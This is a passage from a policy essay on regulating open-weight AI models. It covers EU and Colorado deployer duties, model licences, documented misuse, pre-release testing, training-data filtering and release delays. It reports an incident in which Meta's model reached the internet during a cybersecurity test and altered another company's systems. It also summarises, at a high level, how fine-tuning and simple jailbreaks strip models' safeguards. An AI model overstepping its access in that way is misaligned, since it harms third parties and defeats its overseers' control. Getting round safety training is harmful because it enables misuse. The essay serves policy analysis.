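Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a deployer is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition leaves out personal, non-professional use, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, a legal category for AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and biometrics. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the text of these duties, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

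- follow the provider's instructions and put a competent person with real authority in charge of overseeing the system
- monitor it, and if it seems to endanger people, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using it on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

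Most deployers were due to start following these rules on August 2, 2026. The European Union amended the Act in July, and the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies couldn't show that they complied. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private employer that buys a screening tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without owing applicants anything under Article 26.

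A few rules for deployers already apply. Since February 2025 they have had to help their staff understand the AI they use, though under the July amendments they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Since August 2, 2026, they have had to disclose deepfakes. On December 2, a ban took effect on using AI to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual material involving children.

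The authorities will depend mainly on deployers to report their own breaches and on complaints from workers or applicants who know that software judged them. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that each country must set up its authority before enforcement can begin in practice. The AI Office, the EU's central enforcement body, can enter business premises and examine records, but it has exclusive powers only over deployers that also built the system or belong to the same corporate group as the company that did. A company that runs someone else's downloaded model will normally answer to a national authority.

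The maximum fine for breaking the Article 26 duties or the deepfake rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. Small firms face the lower figure, so a company with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000 for ignoring Article 26.

### Colorado and other states

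Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and repealed it weeks before it was due to take effect. The law would have required developers and deployers to run risk programmes and assess their systems for discrimination. Industry strongly opposed it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

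The replacement applies to anyone doing business in Colorado who uses automated technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A deployer must tell people that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role. That person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a review by a human who can overturn the decision. The law does not cover chatbots that only provide information or some uses of AI against fraud and robocalls.

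Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, classes a breach as a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix any fixable problem, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm that has never sent a notice may therefore avoid a penalty by starting to send them once it receives the attorney general's letter.

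Breaches of a duty to give notice will also be hard to detect. People on the Registry knew when a telemarketer ignored it because they got the call. A job applicant who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software ranked them. Regulators will therefore get fewer useful complaints than the FTC got about unwanted calls, and would need to inspect companies themselves to make up the difference.

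Colorado is one of many states with AI laws. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Illinois prohibits discriminatory AI in hiring, and California regulates automated employment systems. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that resembled Colorado's original law.

### Licence terms

Most popular open-weight models come with licences that allow almost any use, although a licence can in principle bind every user of a downloaded model, wherever they live. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do with the model. Another 61.4% had permissive licences such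 as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which software developers wrote for ordinary code and which do not restrict what the model is used for.

Even where a use policy exists, it may not bind anyone. It usually needs the user's agreement, and American courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that users don't have to click. A broad permissive licence can also override a separate policy that forbids certain uses. These licences rest on copyright, which may not cover the weights. About a fifth of the 500 models belong to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the pages that accompany the models don't mention it, so a user could read them all without learning that it exists.

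The developer would also have to find out about a breach, and it has no view of what people do with a downloaded copy. A company that advertises a forbidden use risks a lawsuit or the loss of its licence, but someone who breaks the terms in private runs little risk. These are the rules that could apply to a person running a downloaded model:

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | How a breach comes to light | Maximum penalty |
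| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Organisations and professionals | Use in a listed area, such as hiring | Own reports, complaints, inspections | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU deepfake disclosure, since August 2026 | Organisations and professionals | Making a deepfake | Someone recognises the fake | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU ban on sexual images, since December 2026 | Organisations and professionals | Using AI for that purpose | Complaints from victims | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
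| Colorado's law, due in January 2027 | Anyone doing business in the state | Technology that sways an important decision | Seldom, because people who get no notice rarely know to complain | $20,000 per violation, often after 60 days to fix it |
| Licence terms, on about a fifth of popular models | Anyone who uses the model | A forbidden use | Seldom, unless the user is open about it | Loss of the licence, perhaps a lawsuit |

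### When a modifier becomes responsible

Companies that download a model often train it further on their own data. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it works and what it was trained on, and someone who modifies the model can take on these duties too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit this to significant modifications.

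Under the guidelines, whether a modification is significant depends mainly on computing power. A modifier takes on new duties when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most capable class of model and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new duties cover only the modification.

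This threshold is far above the compute needed to make a model dangerous. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens of new text therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lowest threshold, a third of 10²³, is some 80,000 times higher. Gomes reports that a few dozen examples, well under a million tokens, are enough to remove a model's safeguards. He calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the people who make the most dangerous changes don't become responsible for the result. The test works better for its main purpose, deciding who has to document a model, than it would as a safety rule.

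A company can also become responsible without doing any training. If it turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the Act will treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for those systems apply. The original provider must then share its documentation, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Colorado's law has a similar rule for people who deliberately adapt a tool to make important decisions. Gomes adds that companies deploying modified models can be liable for defects under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026.

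Hobbyists are mostly exempt from these rules. The Act's deployer duties do not apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes, and it does not cover systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or disclosure rules, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### Who runs open-weight models

There is no reliable census of the people who run open-weight models. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a data centre that fetches the weights again for each new server can add hundreds of downloads, while someone who gets the file from a friend adds none. The counts also don't show what people did with the weights after downloading them. The sizes of the groups below are therefore much less certain than their behaviour.

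**Companies and public bodies** run downloaded models to keep their data in-house, cut costs or adapt a model to their own work. Gomes emphasises organisations in poorer countries, which often lack the hardware to train a model but can run a smaller one on ordinary servers. Otherwise, they would usually have to send their data to a foreign provider. These users can be identified and located, and most already deal with regulators.

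Hosting services run open-weight models on their own machines and charge customers for each request, whereas model libraries such as Hugging Face's let people download the files. Customers of a hosting service never receive the weights, so the service can keep records, notice abuse and close accounts, much as an originating provider can with a robocaller. These customers' use of an open-weight model is about as easy to control as their use of a closed one, provided the service wants to control it.

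**Hobbyists** run models at home, where free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let them use compressed versions on ordinary computers. *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) describes a Berkeley student who installed a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safety features on a laptop in 15 minutes. Small models have improved a great deal in the three years since. Hobbyists may be the largest group, and most of them harm nobody. The worst documented exception is sexual imagery, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

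**Criminals and states** are probably the smallest group. Harris writes of hundreds or even thousands of organised groups worldwide, including militaries, intelligence agencies, crime syndicates and terrorists. Few of them could train a model close to the best open ones, so published weights give most of them a model they could not make themselves. He does not explain how he arrived at the number, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

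### What documented misuse shows

Criminals have sold chatbots under the name WormGPT since 2023. In 2025, Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, found that two newer versions ran on other companies' models. One used Grok through xAI's service, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people fine-tune open-weight models for malicious tasks. The Mixtral version supports that claim better than the Grok one. Two products are too few to show what most criminals use, but they show that some will pay for a closed model even though open ones are free. A closed model's developer can shut down those criminals' accounts, as ElevenLabs did with the magician who cloned Biden's voice.

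Other evidence of misuse covers more cases but gives less detail about the models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it happens are limited. It also reports growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks, much of it from security analyses by AI companies.

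This evidence mostly covers closed models. An AI company can study misuse on its own service, where it has the records, but it cannot see what someone does with a downloaded model on their own computer. If criminals moved from closed to open-weight models, company reports might show misuse falling. A lack of cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

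### The compliant share, harm by harm

The compliant share differs from one type of AI harm to another. Nobody has measured these shares, so the estimates below are judgments based on who causes each harm.

| Harm | Who mostly causes it | Compliant share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased hiring decisions | Employers and their suppliers | Nearly all |
| Careless deployment | Companies, public bodies and their staff | Most |
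| Fraud | Criminals | Almost none |
| Cyberattack | Criminals and states | Almost none |
| Biological weapons | A few people or states | None, apart from accidents in lawful laboratories |

For AI rules, biased hiring is roughly equivalent to the ordinary telemarketing that the early Registry targeted. An employer has to give its name to hire anyone, and it can lose money in court. Most employers that use a biased tool probably don't know it is biased, so telling them could change what they do.

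Even when the compliant share is high, the duty may achieve little. Suppose, using invented figures, that compliant employers cause 95% of the bias and the duty leads them to cut it by 30%. Then R, the fraction of harm that the measure removes, is about 28%. The cut could well be smaller, because a notice tells an applicant that software was involved but does not make the software fairer. Employers and regulators may also disagree about what counts as fair. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually incompatible.

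An employer that abandons its hiring software to avoid the paperwork goes back to human recruiters, who have biases of their own. The duty would then look like a complete success in any count of biased algorithms, even though applicants might be no better off.

Careless deployment includes a clinic trusting a summary that nobody checked, or a firm leaving private records where a chatbot can repeat them. Many of those responsible are lawful organisations, but the people inside them don't necessarily follow the rules. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. Suspicion is weak evidence, and the survey concerned public tools rather than downloaded models, but it suggests that placing a duty on a company doesn't ensure that its staff comply. Some careless users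 are also hobbyists, whom the EU duties don't cover.

Fraud is the closest match to the illegal robocall. The EU's exemption for personal, non-professional activity probably doesn't protect someone who runs scams for a living. But writing a scam script is not a high-risk use under the Act, so the Article 26 duties don't apply. The deepfake rule does apply to a fraudster who clones a voice, though the fraudster will ignore it. If 2% of the harm came from actors who comply, the duty would remove only that 2%.

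Cyberattacks look much the same, except that lawful security teams also use AI to break into systems when testing their clients' defences. A duty on everyone who uses AI for hacking would mostly reach these testers, whose work reduces the harm from attacks. If it discouraged enough of them, it could increase that harm.

The evidence on biological weapons concerns what models could help people do, rather than attacks people have carried out with them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. People planning an attack will not file incident reports about it. Counting the compliant share also makes less sense here, because one attack could outweigh every other harm in the table.

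### The case for regulating use

Many people who oppose rules on AI models want rules on how people use them. Their argument is strong, and much of it holds even if AI can cause harm.

The case for placing legal duties on deployers is that harm depends on use. The same model can write a hospital's reminder letter or a fraudster's fake one, and its developer cannot know in advance which it will write. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or word processor, who cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse the product. He argues that if the law made creators liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

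Existing law already punishes crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* points out that someone who hurts a person with a hammer is guilty, and that lawmakers don't write a separate legal code for making hammers. It argues that compliance rules for developers would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which gives it a reason to prefer this conclusion, but its point about criminal liability is correct.

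Rules on use can also separate honest from dishonest uses when a model cannot tell them apart. The FTC's ban on fake product reviews applies to the people behind the reviews, not to the developers of the models that write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews Take the Right Approach to Regulating AI* defends this choice by pointing out that a spammer's request may look just like one from a real customer who wants help with the wording. Training a model to refuse both would take a useful tool away from honest people.

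Such rules also last longer. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' records, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* notes. A rule based on how much computing went into a model may be out of date within a year or two.

Open-weight models add another reason to put legal duties on users. The developer may be in China or elsewhere, beyond the reach of the country where the harm occurs, and ordering the developer to withdraw a model won't remove weights already on the internet. A user who lives in that country is within reach of its courts. Once a model is public, a government may have no one else to regulate except the companies the user depends on.

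### Finding the user, and stopping them

The standard objection to regulating use is that a rule does nothing if nobody can find the user. Harris makes this objection because developers of open-weight models can't see who runs them, and adds that under 2023 law it was unclear at best whether anyone was liable for wrongdoing the models made possible.

This objection holds while the model is being used but is weaker afterward, because phone companies and banks still have records of the calls and payments. Enforcing a rule against fraud doesn't require knowing which model the fraudster ran.

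The warranty calls are a more serious problem for the use-only position because the authorities knew who was responsible. Courts had banned Cox and Jones by name from telemarketing, but the two men continued. Punishing use works on people who are within reach and have something to lose. For others, identifying them solves only part of the problem. A state's hackers, for example, may be identified and still never be tried.

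Some harms are also too large to deal with afterwards. The hammer comparison works because one person with a hammer can hurt only a few people before someone stops them. For explosives, the law regulates making and selling as well as use. Whether an AI model is more like a hammer or an explosive depends on what it can do. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, one witness argued that nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so regulating it one use at a time becomes a losing game of whac-a-mole for the most extreme risks.

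The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It proposes regulating the large companies that build the most advanced AI, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, because rules on uses or on single models may miss the most distinctive risks. The proposal leaves room for other kinds of rule, so a government could regulate both use and developers. For example, it could require employers to explain hiring decisions and developers to test for biological risks, since the two duties address different people and different harms.

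### What duties on deployers can do

The best defence of deployer duties is that they were mostly meant for lawful organisations, not criminals. The EU's high-risk list covers hiring, schools and credit because lawful organisations can do serious damage in these areas without intending to. A bank could wrongly refuse thousands of loans using an ordinary model with its safeguards intact. Developers can test for some of these problems, but the bank knows its own customers and decides how much to trust the output. A duty on the bank should not be judged by whether it stops scammers, just as the Do Not Call Registry should not be blamed for calls from people who never intended to check it.

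Duties can also make it easier for people to sue. In a negligence case, a court must decide whether a company took reasonable care, and with a new technology there may be no settled practice to compare the company's conduct with. A written duty to monitor a system, keep its logs and put a competent person in charge gives the court a benchmark, and the logs provide evidence. This could matter even if regulators rarely fine companies, because insurers and companies' own lawyers pay attention to what a court would expect.

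Under Colorado's law, people cannot sue over a missing notice. But if someone sues for discrimination over a decision that the technology materially influenced, the law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A developer is generally not liable when a deployer uses its system in ways the developer never intended or documented. The law also voids contract terms that shift a company's responsibility for its own discrimination to someone else. An employer that downloads a general-purpose model and turns it into a hiring tool therefore probably bears most of the risk. That seems fair, since the employer chose to use the model this way, and it gives the employer a good reason to test the tool first.

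A duty on deployers could also help against deliberate harm, even when the person responsible ignores it, if other companies enforce it. Carriers could refuse the warranty calls without judging whether each message was true, because the callers had no consent. Similarly, a rule that deployers must label deepfakes could let a social network remove an unlabelled one without proving that it was meant to deceive.

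How much a duty to label AI content adds depends on what is already illegal. In New Hampshire, a jury had to consider whether laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate covered an unofficial primary, and it acquitted Kramer. Proving that his recording carried no AI label would have been much easier. But the FCC had already fined him for using a false caller ID, which was nearly as easy to prove, and he didn't pay.

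## Decisions made before a model's weights are published

Duties on deployers apply to people who already have a model. The developer can act earlier, while it alone holds the weights. Only a few organisations can train near-frontier models, and they are easy to identify, so at this stage the developer fits the definition of a chokepoint better than any phone carrier.

That control ends when the developer publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the controls on a closed model, such as monitoring and withdrawal, as "lost permanently" after an open release. Tse and colleagues point out that if the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the correction helps only the users who choose to install it. Anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep using it.

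### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that screen requests and answers. Someone who has the weights can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning the model and run it without the filters.

Many recent open models have weak safeguards. When AISI gave hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the safeguards hardly interfered. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed the next version's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed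 against Claude with its safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison deserves some suspicion, but their figure for GLM is consistent with what the other testers found.

Stronger safeguards would help against casual misuse but would not stop a determined person. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so expensive. At present it is cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised a closed model's safety training for less than 20 cents, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. He takes this as evidence that the weakness isn't specific to open models. He is right, but OpenAI can inspect what customers submit and close their accounts, which a developer can't do once others are running its published weights on their own machines.

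A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but little about how dangerous the model was, because the answer may not have been correct or usable. To assess the danger, a developer has to measure what the model can do without safeguards.

### Testing the version an attacker would use

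Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises the biology results. On a test of practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two Chinese models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological capabilities of open models, and it published the weights.

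This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but its result depends on which attacker the tester has in mind. A model that gives no help to a state weapons programme could help three people with biology degrees a lot. Zhang argues that developers often don't define the attacker clearly, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing.

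Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can tighten Claude's safeguards if it judged wrongly, but a developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want the warning levels in pre-release tests set lower for open models.

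OpenAI's comparison with models that were already public is a common way to judge a release. It measures *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can do without it. This standard is fair for one release but poor for a series, because if each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, every release passes and the danger keeps rising.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

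Instead of teaching a model to keep quiet about something, a developer can try not to teach it the subject. Models pick up most of their core knowledge in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which they learn from trillions of words of text, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Casper and colleagues review several experiments in which filtering the pretraining text substantially reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. The filtering cost less than 1% of the training compute in one of them, though it also threw out many harmless documents. (Kyle O'Brien, who led that experiment, is a co-author of the review.)

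The results are mixed, though. OpenAI found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Moonshot has since tried it for hacking. When the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from training so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

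| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, and would have gained 57 without the cuts. Most of its hacking ability seems to have come with its general improvement at programming, which Moonshot wanted.

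Moonshot kept its promise on this test, because the released model scores below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it, but it did not keep its promise on AISI's tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model was the first open-weight model to match a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Breaking into a whole network takes long planning as well as knowledge of software flaws, and removing hacking material may do little to reduce a model's ability to plan.

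K3.1 Pro is also a weak test of what filtering can achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer sharpens particular skills. If the cuts affected only that stage, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking in pretraining. The 81% score also does not measure how much further training would restore the missing skill.

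### Resisting tampering, delaying and withholding

Some researchers are developing training methods to make safeguards harder to remove, but so far these methods add little protection. According to Gomes, AISI found in 2025 that users could undo existing methods within minutes.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first through its own service and later as published weights. During the first stage, it can see what people try to do with the model and change its plans. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 12 days after announcing the model. That is enough time to notice an obvious problem but not to study a subtle one.

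British and American government testers examined K3 during a similar interval. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. K3 was also much weaker than the best closed models. It never gained control in 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Moonshot then published the weights. That decision is defensible given K3's weaker capabilities but hard to defend given that its safeguards failed, and the testers had no say in it.

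The last option is not to publish. Many AI companies have adopted safety policies that promise to give a model extra protection or keep it private if it crosses a set level of ability. Zhang doubts whether these promises would survive commercial pressure. He also reports that government bodies recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

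Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Open models let users keep their data in-house and let researchers, including some at AISI, study a model's inner workings. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which takes the risks seriously, says the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk.

### Laws that apply before release

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses *systemic risk*. This category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train belongs in it. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks and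 report serious incidents. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this power has little effect once the weights are public.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they deploy. Publishing weights counts as deployment. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company can publish a powerful model with far fewer obligations.

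New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

So neither state law lets an official stop a release. Zhang observes that on weapons and hacking, governments have mostly required openness about risks and left the technical measures to developers. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that has promised not to publish a model above a certain level of danger can therefore be fined for publishing one, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

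### The dispute over the American safety review

The Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models in 2026 and has said little about how it works. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were opposing proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and they also succeeded in that. By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

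MacCarthy also opposes a general ban but thinks the campaign went too far. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy describes the review, publishing the weights would exempt the new version from it. That is backwards, because Meta can still correct or withdraw a closed model if the review misses something.

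MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review, which is the hardest part of his proposal. A review before release needs only the developer's cooperation, but once a developer anywhere publishes a model, a ban has to work through the companies that host it or rent out machines to run it. MacCarthy calls the current scheme "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to take part risk export controls, but that threat works much better on Meta than on a developer in Beijing.

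### Whether others will publish anyway

That difference is the basis of the main objection to restricting releases. A careful developer that withholds a model bears the whole burden, while users switch to a model from a less careful developer, often one in China, which is another form of substitution.

Gomes makes a broader version of the argument, which he calls the open-weight paradox. He expects that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, demand will move to foreign providers and informal channels where nobody can audit what people do. His evidence comes largely from export controls on AI chips, which smugglers have evaded, and it may apply only partly to model weights. He also accepts that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of the activity visible, so he objects mainly to restriction without such an alternative.

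MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people ignore the bans. The comparison with guns is weak because someone has to make and move each gun, whereas one copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it. His better reply is that the United States could require safety checks on every model sold there, foreign or domestic, and use that rule as leverage in talks with China.

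*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much one developer's restraint would achieve. It measures the gap by taking an open model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models and was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, the best remaining open model would have been at least as good as Ergo, so the open frontier would have been at most 84 days further behind in general ability.

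The objection is much weaker against testing and data filtering. A developer that tests a model thoroughly can still publish it, and Moonshot's cuts did not stop K3.1 Pro from leading the open models. Some Chinese developers also take care over safety. Moonshot made its cuts although no Western law required them, and Z.AI helped write the framework that recommends lower warning levels for open releases. But Z.AI's GLM-5.3 did very badly in Anthropic's safeguard tests, so it is not yet clear whether the framework will change what Z.AI publishes.

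As with phone carriers, one careless company can undo the precautions of the others. But the 2024 call traces included 714 providers, and far fewer companies develop frontier open-weight models, so an agreement among these developers is at least imaginable.

### How long the gap is

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ because they measure different abilities on different dates. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*. The latest is Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the length of task that open and closed models can complete.

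| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag was measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full gap is probably longer than any of these figures.

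Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are longer for hacking than most of those for general ability, and the hacking estimates show no clear trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It later found that K3.1 Pro matched a five-month-old closed model, which is within the July range.

### What a few months are worth

Attackers can wait out a delay in releasing open models, so the benefit of a delay depends on what defenders can finish before the release.

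The best evidence that a delay can be useful comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had brought strong abilities of the same kind to anyone who could download it. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such restrictions were already pointless. The number of vulnerabilities found suggests that the restriction was useful, though it comes from Anthropic's account of its own programme.

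Once a flaw is found, however, it still has to be fixed. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies used to have longer to get everyone to install a fix. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures came in October, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects it to take a long time to level off. Five months was evidently enough time to find many of the problems but not to fix them.

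The lag also recurs with each new generation of models. If defenders always get closed models five months before attackers get open ones of the same strength, they have five months to prepare for each generation. A rule that lengthened the gap from three months to six would double the preparation time, but a rule that binds only one developer would lengthen the gap much less.

A delay of a few months may do very little to reduce other harms. Vaccines and laboratory controls can take years, so briefly delaying the publication of a model with dangerous biological knowledge mostly postpones the risk. Withholding such a model is justified only if it stays private for much longer, which requires other developers to withhold theirs too. Fraud with a cloned voice doesn't require a frontier model, and the tools for it are already public.

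## Deepfake image models: hosting sites and payment companies

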